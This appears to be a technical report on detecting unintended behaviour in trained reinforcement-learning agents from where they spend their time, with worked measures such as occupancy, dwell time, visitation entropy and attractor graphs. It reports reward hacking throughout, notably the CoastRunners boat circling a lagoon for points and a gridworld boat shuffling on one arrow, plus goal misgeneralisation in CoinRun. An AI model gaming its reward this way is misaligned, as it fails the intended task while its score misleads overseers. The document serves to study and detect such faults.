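# Detecting unintended behaviours in trained reinforcement learning agents from state visitation patterns

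## What unintended behaviour is and why the score can hide it

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought more reward. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go. Others have scored well while doing something nobody wanted, and the score alone can't distinguish them from successes. One way to detect them is to record where a trained program spends its time, then examine the places where it lingers or keeps returning.

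The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most players understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, and trained the program on the score.

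The program did not need to finish the race to score highly. It found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players. OpenAI did not report how many players or runs that figure was based on. More importantly, it reported that circling earned more points than anyone could earn by completing the course in the normal way.

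Some later accounts get the details wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine behaviour, calls CoastRunners an Atari game. It is not among the hundred or so titles in the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the documentation of the standard Atari test suite. The researchers were using Universe, a platform that let a program view a screen and use a keyboard and mouse. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), lists Atari games and Flash browser games as separate collections and mentions training on "several racing Flash games". CoastRunners was almost certainly one of those. The difference matters for recording where a program goes, because the Atari suite can provide all 128 bytes of the console's memory at every step, whereas programs in Universe had no special access to a game's internals and worked from the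 screen image.

A second error is DeepMind's (2020) description of the reward as a shaping reward, meaning extra reward that designers add to guide learning towards the real objective. In OpenAI's own account, nobody added any reward. The points were the game's own score, and the mistake was trusting it.

### The basic vocabulary

The *agent* is the program that acts, and its *environment* is whatever it acts on. A *state* is the full situation at one moment. In CoastRunners, it includes where every boat is, how fast each is moving, and which targets are standing. In each state the agent takes an *action*, such as steering left, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent often sees only part of the state. For example, a single picture of the boat does not show its speed.

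A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and it may be *stochastic*, which means that it gives each action a probability and draws one at random. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be zero or negative. The *return* is the total reward collected, often with later rewards counted for less. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, a paper on explaining what such agents do, write the return from step $t$ onwards in the usual way:

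$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward received $k$ steps later, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count nearly as much as the next one, and lower values make the agent more short-sighted.

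*Training* means running the policy many times and adjusting the network to raise the expected return. One recorded run is a *rollout*, and the sequence of states and actions in it is a *trajectory*. After training, the policy normally stays fixed, and its designers grade it by the average return over a batch of rollouts.

That grade is only as good as the reward. Designers can seldom write down everything they want, so they train on a *proxy reward*, something measurable that they hope correlates with what they want. The CoastRunners score was a proxy for racing well, and it might have been a decent one on another course. Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or if the track had lacked a lagoon. Reading the reward rule alone would not have exposed the problem, because the exploit depended on the combination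 of the rule, the layout and the reappearing targets.

### Three ways to go wrong

In this report, unintended behaviour means a recurring pattern in what the agent does that its designers did not want, whatever the cause. The pattern must recur because a single crash may be bad luck. Rachum and colleagues add that a policy can show a given behaviour strongly or faintly, and that behaviour is limited in scope, so a warehouse robot may stack boxes perfectly and still drive too fast towards people.

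The boat is a case of *reward hacking*, which is unintended behaviour that earns a high proxy reward while failing the intended task. The agent has learned the rewarded behaviour very well, so the failure does not come from a lack of skill.

A *policy bug* is unintended behaviour that is poor even by the agent's own reward. One is easy to construct in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The player must press the fire button to make the ball appear, both at the start and after each lost life. Until then, according to the Farama Foundation, the screen does not change, no reward arrives and the episode does not end. If helper software pressed the button during training and the policy were later run without it, the agent might lose a life and then stay stuck on a motionless screen forever. No designer wants this behaviour and the reward does not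 favour it, but the policy never learned what to do when the ball is missing.

The third source is the pursuit of a wrong goal that happened to fit the training levels, often called *goal misgeneralisation*. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which always sits at the far end of the ordinary training levels. In those levels, trying to reach the coin and trying to reach the end earn the same reward. When researchers moved the coin elsewhere, trained agents often ran past it to the end, even though the reward had been correct throughout training. Unlike the frozen Breakout player, the CoinRun agent still moves through the level and dodges obstacles competently, but it pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

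These categories are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. Once the coin has moved, running past it also scores poorly under the agent's own reward, so an observer who saw only the failed levels could reasonably call it a policy bug. To tell the two apart, the observer needs to know what the training levels were like and have some evidence that the agent is heading for a particular place.

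### What an average return leaves out

Reward hacking can earn the same score as the intended behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) shows this with the boat race, a miniature version of CoastRunners. The track is a ring of eight cells around a central wall, and four of the cells carry an arrow. The agent loses one point for every step and gains three for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. The designers want the agent to complete laps, but it can also collect points by repeatedly stepping onto one arrow tile and backing off.

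An agent that drives round the ring enters an arrow tile on every second step, and so does an agent that moves back and forth on and off a single arrow tile. If both start from the cell just before an arrow, they each receive +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on, and have 100 points after 200 steps. Because their rewards are identical at every step, no statistic computed from the reward alone can distinguish the two agents, whatever the discount factor.

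The gridworld environment distinguishes them with a second score that the agent never sees, on which the shuffler earns nothing. Agents do find this exploit in practice. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) needed ten well-behaved boat-race agents as starting points and had to train them on the hidden score, because an agent trained on the proxy reward alone discovers the exploit. Outside toy worlds, such a hidden score rarely exists, because designers who could easily compute it would have trained the agent on it.

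In the gridworld the policies tie on the proxy, whereas in CoastRunners the worse policy scored higher. A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, suggests that this hazard is close to universal. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy return while lowering the expected return under the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this is possible only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant, which means it gives every policy the same expected return. The theorem shows that bad policies exist but leaves open whether training will ever reach one. Useful unhackable pairs of proxy and true reward do always exist when the choice is limited to deterministic policies or to a finite set of stochastic ones. Still, the theorem implies that being close to the true reward is not enough to ensure that a proxy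 ranks every pair of policies correctly.

With the other two sources, the average score can hide which fault an agent has. Suppose a CoinRun agent collects the coin in 60 per cent of new levels. It may have learned to go to the coin, but stop at a difficult ledge in the other 40 per cent. Or it may have learned to always run to the end, and only collect the coin when it is on the way. The first agent needs more practice at ledges and the second needs training levels with the coin in varied places, but their average scores are the same. The second agent could even score perfectly on the original training levels.

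Averages can also hide rare faults. If a Breakout agent scores 400 points in nineteen rollouts and freezes at 20 points in the twentieth, its mean is 381, and a slightly weaker agent with no fault could have the same mean. Looking at the spread of returns would reveal the fault in this example, but not in an agent that freezes late, after it has already collected a respectable total.

### Looking at where the agent goes

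The two boat-race agents that no reward statistic can distinguish are easy to tell apart by where they spend their time. One spends an eighth of its time in each of eight cells, while the other spends half its time in each of two. In its simplest form, the method is to run the trained policy, record the states it passes through, find places where it stays longer or returns more often than expected, and have a person inspect what it is doing there. The main quantities are the share of time spent in each state (the occupancy measure) and the length of each unbroken stay (the dwell time).

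Developers have long done something like this by eye. Dharna and colleagues describe how Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. The agent left its starting room but then stayed in one part of the first town. Whidden studied that spot and found that it had animated water, flowers and people walking about, which kept changing the screen enough to earn the novelty reward. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to get the agent to explore the map. Whidden could diagnose the problem mostly from where the agent stayed. But this was a single agent with an obvious fixation, watched by the person who had written its reward, and a method for general use has to work in harder conditions.

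This approach addresses a different question from most work on explaining such agents. A common technique marks the pixels or input features that most influenced one action. For the boat in the lagoon, it might correctly highlight the next target as the boat turns towards it. This would not reveal the fault, because each turn is a reasonable way to hit a target and the fault appears only over many turns. Rachum and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in answer to one request in ten. The service's habit of playing the song needs explaining, even though no single playing does. They pooled three surveys of the field and sorted the papers by what each tried to explain, counting 105 on single actions, 11 on single trajectories and 192 on whole policies. They found no method that let a user point to a particular recurring behaviour and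 ask why it occurs.

One remedy is to express the behaviour as a number calculated from the policy, such as the average probability of accelerating across a fixed set of situations in which a person stands ahead. This needs no new rollouts, and it lets researchers trace the number back to the network's weights. But someone has to name the behaviour first, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to write down "circles in the lagoon" before seeing it. Records of visited states can reveal patterns that no one had thought to look for. However, they require rollouts, and they reflect the environment as well as the policy, since almost any agent that has to pass through a narrow corridor will record visits there.

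An agent can often return to a state or linger in it harmlessly. A boat that races properly passes the same bend on every lap, and a goalkeeper ought to stay near the goal. Returning and lingering are suspicious only when the agent does more of either than we expect the task to require, and most of the difficulty is in setting that expectation.

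## How to measure where an agent spends its time

To judge whether an agent stays in a state too long or returns to it too often, an observer must first measure both. Researchers use several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same rollout. Each measure also depends on a rule for deciding when two moments in a rollout are the same state. That rule is obvious in a small grid, so grids are the easiest place to start.

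### Occupancy

The occupancy measure, or share of time spent in each state, comes in several forms. If $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and a rollout lasts $T$ steps, the finite-horizon occupancy of a state $s$ is

$$d_T(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_t = s)$$

The probability $P$ accounts for randomness in the start state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. In practice an observer runs the policy many times, counts the steps in $s$ and divides by the total number of steps.

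Some environments never end an episode. There the natural quantity is the long-run occupancy, the limit of $d_T(s)$ as $T$ grows. Theoretical work often uses a discounted version instead, which weights time in the same way as the discounted return:

$$d_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one.

Plain visit counts are usually better than discounted ones for finding faults, because a discount that makes sense for training can hide a fault that starts late. Suppose an agent plays well for 500 steps and then freezes for the last 500. The frozen state has a finite-horizon occupancy of one half, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted occupancy is below 1 per cent, because $0.99^{500}$ is about 0.007.

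Occupancy also has a state-action form, $d_T(s,a)$, the share of steps on which the agent is in $s$ and takes action $a$. This form has a direct link to the score. If the reward $r(s,a)$ depends only on the state and the action, the expected total reward over $T$ steps is

$$T\sum_{s,a} d_T(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

The score is therefore a weighted sum of occupancies. Many different sets of occupancies have the same sum, so a record of visits can distinguish agents with the same score. But two policies with the same state-action occupancies earn the same expected total under every reward of this kind.

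In robotics, "occupancy" has a different meaning. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (Bigazzi, 2023) describes indoor robots that build "occupancy grid maps" as they explore. A cell in such a map is occupied if it contains an obstacle, regardless of how much time the robot spends there.

### Stays, returns and revisits

Occupancy does not capture the timing of visits. Suppose two agents each spend 20 of 100 steps in a doorway, giving both an occupancy of 0.2. One stays there for 20 consecutive steps and may be jammed against the door frame. The other passes through once every five steps and may be walking in circles.

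*Dwell time* separates them. If the agent enters a region $B$ at step $t$, its dwell time is the number of consecutive steps it stays:

$$D = \min\{k \geq 1 : s_{t+k} \notin B\}$$

The agent that stands still has a dwell time of 20, and the one that passes through has a dwell time of 1 on every visit.

*Return time* measures the gap between visits. If the agent is in $s$ at step $t$ and somewhere else at step $t+1$, then

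$$R = \min\{k \geq 2 : s_{t+k} = s\}$$

For the doorway, the agent that passes through has a return time of 5, and the agent that left for good has none. The term "return time" is unrelated to "return" in the sense of total reward.

Over a long run in which the agent keeps coming back, the averages of these quantities determine the occupancy. Each cycle consists of a stay of $\bar D$ steps and an absence of $\bar R - 1$ steps, so

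$$d_\infty(s) = \frac{\bar D}{\bar D + \bar R - 1}$$

An agent that visits a state for one step in every five has an occupancy of $1/(1+4) = 0.2$. An agent that repeatedly stays for 20 steps and leaves for 80 has the same occupancy. Occupancy determines only the ratio of time in the state to time away, not how long each visit lasts.

A rollout can end before the agent leaves a state, which makes long stays easy to underestimate. *AI Safety Gridworlds* gives an example in which an adversary tries to predict which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other. The agent was trained with Rainbow, a learning algorithm that, in this set-up, takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The agent learned to press "up" and bump into the wall until a random action moved it left or right, which made its choice of box hard to predict. If half of all random actions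 move it left or right, the agent leaves with probability $\varepsilon/2$ at each step, so its average dwell time is $2/\varepsilon$ steps.

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the average stay at the wall is four steps, and the trick works. By the end of training $\varepsilon$ had fallen to 0.01, which raises the average to 200 steps, but an episode lasts at most 100. On this arithmetic about 60 per cent of episodes would end with the agent still at the wall. An observer who averaged only completed stays would leave out these unfinished ones, which are the stays that matter, and should instead record them as "at least 100 steps". The wall-bumping also shows that a long stay can be a sensible tactic at one setting and a fault at another. It was plainly a fault elsewhere in the suite, where trained agents sometimes bumped into the same wall for a whole episode after the researchers moved a bridge over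 lava by one cell.

The *revisit rate* is the share of steps on which the agent is in a state it has already visited in that rollout. If the rollout has $T$ steps and $n$ distinct states, the rate is $1 - n/T$. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, identifies repeats similarly, but compares each tool call together with its reply. It counts a trajectory as a loop if it contains even one repeat. This rule makes sense when an agent is searching for information, since an identical call with an identical reply adds nothing, but in a race it would count every boat that started a second lap as looping.

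*PokeRL* (2026), which trains agents to play Pokémon Red, uses a looser rule. It classes an episode as a loop if the agent visited a single map position more than ten times, or if a detector of repetitive button presses fired more than 20 times. If the visit counter goes up on every step, standing on a tile for eleven steps counts the same as crossing it on eleven separate trips. Counting entries to the tile would measure how often the agent returns, and timing each stay would measure how long it dwells there.

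### Entropy of visitation

Entropy condenses the whole set of occupancies into one number for how widely an agent spreads its time:

$$H = -\sum_s d(s)\log_2 d(s)$$

The entropy $H$ is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An agent that never leaves one state has an entropy of zero. An agent that divides its time equally among $n$ states has an entropy of $\log_2 n$, the highest possible for $n$ states. The value $2^H$ is often easier to interpret because it behaves like an effective number of states.

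Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, worked out how a single step changes the entropy within a rollout. After $N$ observations, one the agent has never had before takes a share of $1/(N+1)$, and the shares of all the others shrink. They prove that such an observation always raises the entropy. It follows from their algebra that the rise is at least $\log_2\frac{N+1}{N}$, which is 1 bit for the second observation and about 0.014 bits for the 101st.

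A repeat visit can raise or lower the entropy. Dupty and colleagues show that it cannot raise the entropy if the state already has a share of visits of at least $2^{-H}$, one over the effective number of states. When an agent has spread its time evenly across several states, each has exactly that share, so any repeat lowers the entropy. But a repeat of a rare state can raise it. After three visits to one room and one to another, the entropy is 0.81 bits, and a second visit to the less-visited room raises it to 0.97. Repeats still limit the maximum entropy, because a rollout of $T$ steps with $r$ repeats has $T - r$ distinct states and therefore an entropy of at most $\log_2(T-r)$.

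Entropy does not depend on which states the agent visits or in what order. An agent that alternates between a mine and a market has the same entropy, one bit, as an agent that alternates between two cells of a dead end.

### The boat race, worked through

The boat race from *AI Safety Gridworlds* shows how these measures behave when the score is useless. Its track is a ring of eight cells, with plain corners and an arrow in the middle cell of each side. The boat starts in the top-left corner. An episode lasts 100 steps, but 96 is more convenient because it makes exactly twelve laps.

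A boat that laps the track clockwise and a boat that moves back and forth between its starting corner and the first arrow both enter an arrow cell 48 times in 96 steps. Each entry earns three points and each step loses one point, so both boats finish with 48 points. But the lapping boat spends 12 steps in each of eight cells, while the other boat spends 48 steps in each of two.

The entropy of the lapping boat's visits is $8 \times \frac{1}{8}\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. For the shuffling boat it is $2 \times \frac{1}{2}\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The return time is eight steps for any cell on the lap and two steps for either cell of the shuffle. Dwell time does not distinguish the two boats, since neither stays in a cell for more than one step.

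The lapping boat is in a cell it has already visited on 88 of 96 steps, and the shuffling boat on 94 of 96. The designers wanted a boat that keeps returning to the same places, so revisiting doesn't indicate a fault here. The shuffling boat's fault shows in how soon it returns to a cell and how little of the track it covers.

Two further agents show where the measures fail. The first moves back and forth between the starting corner and the first arrow for 24 steps, then does the same at each of the other corners, completing one lap in 96 steps. The second laps the track in the wrong direction and never earns an arrow bonus. The table also includes the hidden score, which the environment's code raises by one point for each clockwise move and lowers by one for each counterclockwise move.

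| Over 96 steps | Clockwise laps | Shuffle on one arrow | Slow lap | Wrong-way laps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward | 48 | 48 | 48 | −96 |
| Steps per visited cell | 12 in each of 8 | 48 in each of 2 | 12 in each of 8 | 12 in each of 8 |
| Entropy (bits) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Revisit rate | 92% | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| Return time (steps) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Hidden score | 96 | 0 | 8 | −96 |

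The slow lap has the same reward, occupancy, entropy and revisit rate as proper racing, although it makes a twelfth of the progress. Return time distinguishes the two, and so does state-action occupancy, because the slow boat goes backwards on 11 of its 12 steps in each arrow cell. The wrong-way boat matches proper racing on every visitation measure in the table and can be detected only from its reward. Visit counts are therefore not a substitute for the score, and no single visit count is enough.

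Trained neural networks show the basic contrast too. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* started with ten networks that lapped properly and searched for nearby weights that kept the proxy reward while changing the actions as much as possible. Three of the ten searches ended with a boat that shuffled on an arrow and made no net progress. The paper's occupancy maps show the region where the boat spends its time shrinking from the whole ring to the area around a single arrow.

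### When two states count as the same

In the grid, two moments count as the same state if the boat is in the same cell. In most environments, someone has to choose a *state abstraction*, a rule for which raw states to count as the same. This choice can change every number above.

The strictest rule for a video game counts two frames as the same state only if they match pixel for pixel. This rule fails if the screen shows a clock. If the boat race displayed a step counter, for example, no two of the 96 frames would match, so all four boats in the table would have a revisit rate of zero, an entropy of $\log_2 96$ (about 6.6 bits) and no return time.

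An observer who compares whole frames, including a visible score, could catch agents that are stuck but miss those that are farming points. The shuffling boat's running total goes 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3, and it never has the same total twice in the same cell. Every frame is therefore new, even though the boat keeps repeating the same movements. A frozen agent's score does not change, so its frames match.

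Repeated visits are easier to detect when the state description leaves out anything that changes merely because time passes or points accumulate. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents in text-based games. It builds a key from fields such as the agent's location, its inventory, the confirmed condition of objects and the available actions. It excludes the step number and the growing episode history because both change even in a loop. Its detector flags a loop only if the agent also repeats the same action under the same key, since repeating an action can be useful once the situation has changed.

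Leaving a clock out of the key used to count state visits can also discard information that matters. The boat in the CoastRunners lagoon timed its circles to reach the targets as they reappeared. A key made only of the boat's position would merge moments when the targets are present with moments when they are gone, although the boat's expected reward differs between them.

#### Downsampled frames and positions

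Shrinking the picture is a way to ignore small differences between frames with little computation. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2021) crops the border of each Atari frame, converts the frame to greyscale, reduces it to 18 by 14 pixels and rounds the brightness values. A full Atari frame is 210 by 160 pixels, so without the cropping, each of the 252 remaining pixels would cover about 130 of the originals. A small ball may barely change the brightness of the block it falls in, and rounding can erase it. Frames with the ball in different places, or with no ball at all, could count as the same state.

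For CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole, Pouget and colleagues round the numbers that describe the state and then take their absolute values. A pole leaning left therefore matches one leaning right by the same amount, which is reasonable for a symmetrical task. However, a swing from one side to the other also counts as a return to the same state.

Levin and Chockler (2024), in *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, use the same method for Atari frames. They note that simplification helps only if it preserves the important information, and they expect an encoder based on features of the scene to work better than grey-scaling. One way to build such an encoder is with learned embeddings, in which a network produces the features.

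If an observer can read the game's internal state, counting visits by object position is cleaner than counting them by pixels. On an Atari console, the observer has to find which of the 128 bytes of memory store positions, because others often hold timers and counters that can make a repeat visit look like a new state. *PokeRL* counts visits to each pair of map coordinates, which ignores animations and text boxes. The count also needs to include the map's identity, because Pokémon Red restarts its coordinates on every map, so a tile inside a house can have the same coordinates as one on a road.

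#### Coarse cells and invented revisits

An abstraction that merges too many states makes agents appear to linger and return when they do neither. For example, an agent that walks straight down a corridor of 100 cells never revisits a cell. If the observer groups the cells into ten blocks of ten, the same walk has a revisit rate of 90 per cent and a dwell time of ten steps in every block.

An agent that jitters on the spot across the border between two blocks produces dozens of one-step visits to both, where a slightly different border would have produced one long stay. A sensible precaution is to count a return only after the agent has moved a minimum distance away. Repeating the analysis with different block sizes and offsets also helps, because a real loop should still appear.

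Coarse cells can still be useful. In the boat race, merging each corner with the arrow that follows it turns the shuffle on one arrow into a single stay of 96 steps. A lapping boat stays in each merged region for two steps, and the slow boat stays for 24. Dwell time then separates all three boats, though it could not separate any of them at full resolution.

Dupty and colleagues compare text observations by exact string matching. They note that this may miss near-duplicates, but that identical situations produce identical text in their household simulator. Their analysis also assumes that every failed action returns the same message, so failing to open a fridge in the kitchen and failing to pick up a cup in the bedroom count as the same observation. This suits their purpose, which is to penalise all kinds of failed action during training, but a record of where the agent spends its time would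 wrongly count these failures as visits to a single place.

#### Density models and pseudo-counts

Under the rules so far, two states either match or they don't. Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced a graded alternative in 2016 to encourage exploration during training. It uses a density model, a program that learns to assign a probability to any frame, with higher probabilities for frames like those it was trained on.

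Let $\rho$ be the probability that the model gives to a frame, and let $\rho'$ be the probability it gives to the same frame after training on it once more. If the model were a simple table with $\hat N$ sightings of this frame out of $\hat n$ in total, those numbers would be $\rho = \hat N/\hat n$ and $\rho' = (\hat N + 1)/(\hat n + 1)$. Solving the two equations for $\hat N$ gives the *pseudo-count*:

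$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}$$

If training the model once more on a frame raises the frame's probability only from 0.100 to 0.109, the pseudo-count is about 10, so the frame is familiar. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, the pseudo-count is about 0.01, so the frame is new to the model. A frame that differs from earlier ones only in a digit of the score can still get a high pseudo-count, because nearly everything in it has appeared before.

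Pseudo-counts avoid the need for a rule to match frames, but they depend on the model used to compute them. A model that gives little weight to small objects will assign high pseudo-counts to frames that differ from common ones only in a small but important detail. Pseudo-counts also change as the model learns, so a comparison of two policies should use the same kind of model, trained separately on the same number of frames from each policy.

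### Memory inside the policy

Some policies carry memory from one step to the next. A recurrent neural network, for example, feeds part of its own activity back into itself. An agent with such a policy can act differently on two visits to the same environment state.

The slow boat needs memory. It steps back eleven times and moves on at the twelfth, so it has to count, and the board doesn't show how many times it has been there. (A policy with no memory could imitate it by stepping back with a probability of eleven twelfths.) Someone who watched only the first 20 steps might conclude that the boat would go back and forth at the first arrow forever. An observer can be sure that a policy with memory is repeating itself only if the environment and the memory both match their states at the same earlier step.

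However, adding the memory to the key can cause the same problem as the clock. In *Traversing the solution space*, recurrent networks of 64 units had to remember three binary values. After the original training, their internal activity settled at a fixed point when there was no new input. The researchers then altered the weights step by step while holding the outputs nearly constant. In one resulting network, the activity kept drifting between inputs, mostly in directions that do not affect the output, while the remembered values stayed the same. Requiring an exact match of internal activity would therefore have recorded a new state at each step, even though the network's behaviour was not changing.

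### How many rollouts are enough

Steps within a rollout depend heavily on one another, so the relevant sample size is the number of rollouts. If a fault appears in a fraction $q$ of rollouts, the chance that it appears in none of $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-q)^n$. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once therefore requires roughly $3/q$ rollouts. This works out to 59 rollouts for a fault that appears in one rollout in 20, and nearly 3,000 for a fault that appears in one in 1,000.

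Measuring how much time an agent spends in a rare fault takes more rollouts than seeing the fault once. Suppose 5 per cent of rollouts freeze and each frozen rollout spends 80 per cent of its time on the frozen screen, so the true average occupancy of that screen is 4 per cent. With 20 rollouts, the standard error is also about 4 percentage points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. With 400 rollouts, the standard error falls to just under 1 point.

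When rollouts differ in length, a state's occupancy depends on how they are combined. Suppose nine rollouts last 100 steps each and a tenth freezes in one state for 10,000. Pooling all the steps gives the frozen state an occupancy of 92 per cent, while averaging the rollouts' separate occupancies gives about 10 per cent. The first figure is the share of steps spent in that state and the second is close to the share of rollouts that freeze, so readers need to know which one is reported. Entropies are also comparable only between rollouts of similar length, because a rollout of $T$ steps can't exceed $\log_2 T$ bits even if the agent visits a new state at every step.

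If a boat behaves deterministically and always starts in the top-left corner, every rollout follows the same trajectory, so running more of them adds no information. Varied rollouts require different start states or added randomness. In their tests, Pouget and colleagues override the policy in randomly chosen states and make the agent repeat its previous action, which takes it to places it would seldom reach by itself. The resulting visit counts describe the disturbed agent, so they should stay separate from the counts for the undisturbed policy.

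Start states need the most care, because a policy can work well from most of them and fail from a few. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* reports an example with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward for running. The researchers tested a trained policy from 30 fixed start states. The robot ran from 25 of them, but from the other five it stood upright and barely moved until the episode ended after 1,000 steps.

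A tester who picked five start states at random from a pool with that failure rate would have a 40 per cent chance of seeing no stall. An altered policy with about the same average return stalled less often but sometimes ended an episode early by rearing up too high. The two policies' returns from the same start states were uncorrelated, so they did poorly from different starts. Keeping a separate record for each start, rather than pooling all 30, would make these differences visible.

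### Visits compared with choices

An agent can visit a state often even if its choices there matter little. Pouget and colleagues tested this by ranking states, keeping the policy's own actions in the top-ranked ones and making the agent repeat its previous action everywhere else. When they ranked states by how often they appeared in the test runs, the simplified policies performed poorly. In CartPole, for example, the pole spends most of its time near the centre, but the agent's decisions matter most when the pole is close to falling.

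Levin and Chockler got more mixed results with the same kind of test. Ranking states by frequency worked well in the Atari game Bowling but not in Krull, where they infer that the important states are not noticeably more common than the rest. Occupancy is good for finding where an agent loses or wastes time, but an observer may have to look at states the agent passes through only briefly to find the choice that led it there.

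Rachum and colleagues go further and propose describing behaviour without any record of visits. They define a *behaviour measure* as any function

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. A larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The average probability of accelerating across a fixed set of situations, the example given earlier, is one such measure.

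Read literally, this definition would include occupancy, since in a fixed environment the policy determines how likely the agent is to be in each state. Rachum and colleagues exclude it in their commentary, where they say that a behaviour measure may use only the probabilities of the agent's actions, not what those actions lead to. They leave out the consequences deliberately, which avoids the computation and sampling noise of rollouts. (They are not entirely consistent, because they also suggest thinking of expected return as a measure over policies, and expected return depends on which states the agent visits.)

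In the boat race, a small change in average behaviour can greatly change where the boat spends its time. One measure of behaviour is the probability of stepping backwards, averaged over the four arrow cells, which is 0 for a boat that laps properly. If the boat instead steps back in the first arrow cell and acts as before in the other seven cells, the measure rises to only 0.25, but the boat never gets past the first arrow again, and the occupancy of six cells falls to zero.

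The measure can also change when the agent's visible behaviour stays the same. The shuffling boat never reaches the other three arrows, so its choices there have no effect on the rollout. If training happened to leave it stepping backwards in those cells too, the measure would be 1 instead of 0.25, even though the visits and score would be the same. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may develop arbitrary habits for observations it never encounters, and that it is hard to choose a fixed set of observations that avoids them for hundreds of policies at once. Among other remedies, they suggest reweighting the observations by the ratio of two occupancies, which would bring visits back into the calculation. This ratio is closely related to the divergence between two policies' occupancies.

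The approaches work best in sequence. Visit records can lead an observer to the first arrow even if nobody suspected a problem there. The observer can then track the agent's probability of stepping backwards in that cell while the designers retrain it. This measure is precise and takes little computation.

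## Loops, traps and attractors under a fixed policy

If a rollout ends while an agent is still circling, the recording doesn't show whether the agent would have circled forever. The policy and the environment are enough to determine the answer in one simple setting, where there are finitely many states, the environment is deterministic, and the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

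### One successor per state

Let $T(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Once training ends and the policy $\pi$ stays fixed, the agent and its environment together form a single rule for getting from one state to the next:

$$f(s) = T(s, \pi(s))$$

Every state has exactly one successor, so drawing an arrow from each state to its successor produces a *functional graph*.

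Every run in such a graph ends in a loop. If the world has $N$ states, the first $N+1$ entries of a run must include some state twice, at steps $i$ and $j$. Since $f$ gives that state the same successor both times, whatever followed step $i$ also follows step $j$, and the stretch between them repeats forever. A loop of one state is a *fixed point*, such as an agent pushing against a wall, and a longer loop is a *cycle*. A run that enters either kind of loop never leaves, so both are called *attractors*. The states that lead to an attractor form its *basin*. A run can end in only one attractor, so each state belongs to exactly one basin.

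A single repeated state in a visit record is therefore enough to predict the rest of the run, provided the state includes any clock and any memory inside the policy.

A grid with two rows of three cells shows all the possibilities. The agent should reach G in the bottom-right corner, where the episode ends.

| Cell | Position | Action | Next cell | Run ends in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | top left | right | B | cycle A–B |
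| B | top middle | left | A | cycle A–B |
| C | top right | up, into the wall | C | fixed point C |
| D | bottom left | up | A | cycle A–B |
| E | bottom middle | right | G | goal |
| G | bottom right | none | G | goal |

A program can fill in the last column by following the arrows. It starts from any unlabelled cell and records each cell it passes. If it returns to a cell from the current walk, it has found a new attractor and labels the whole walk with it. If it reaches a cell from an earlier walk, it gives the current walk that cell's label. Starting at A, it goes to B and back, which reveals the cycle. It finds the fixed point from C, reaches the labelled cell A from D, and reaches the goal from E. The program computes each successor once, so the work is proportional to the number of states.

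The agent succeeds from one of its five possible starts. The graph also shows that it gets stuck in a loop in three of the four failures and at a wall in the other.

An attractor can be intended behaviour or a fault, and the graph alone doesn't show which. In the boat race, proper racing and shuffling on one arrow are both cycles, of eight and two cells respectively. A *trap* is an attractor, or a region the agent rarely leaves, that lies outside the intended goal, so counting traps requires specifying the goal first.

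### A robot that turned left and right forever

Policies with excellent scores can still have loops of this kind. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a target and kept 780 that succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time in training. The robot receives seven distance readings and the angle and distance to the target. At each step it moves forward or turns left or right on the spot.

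In one simulated run the robot turned right, then left, then right again. The policy was deterministic and each pair of turns brought back the same readings, so the robot would have kept turning forever. When the researchers placed an obstacle 30 degrees to its left, the changed readings broke the loop, and the robot drove to the target.

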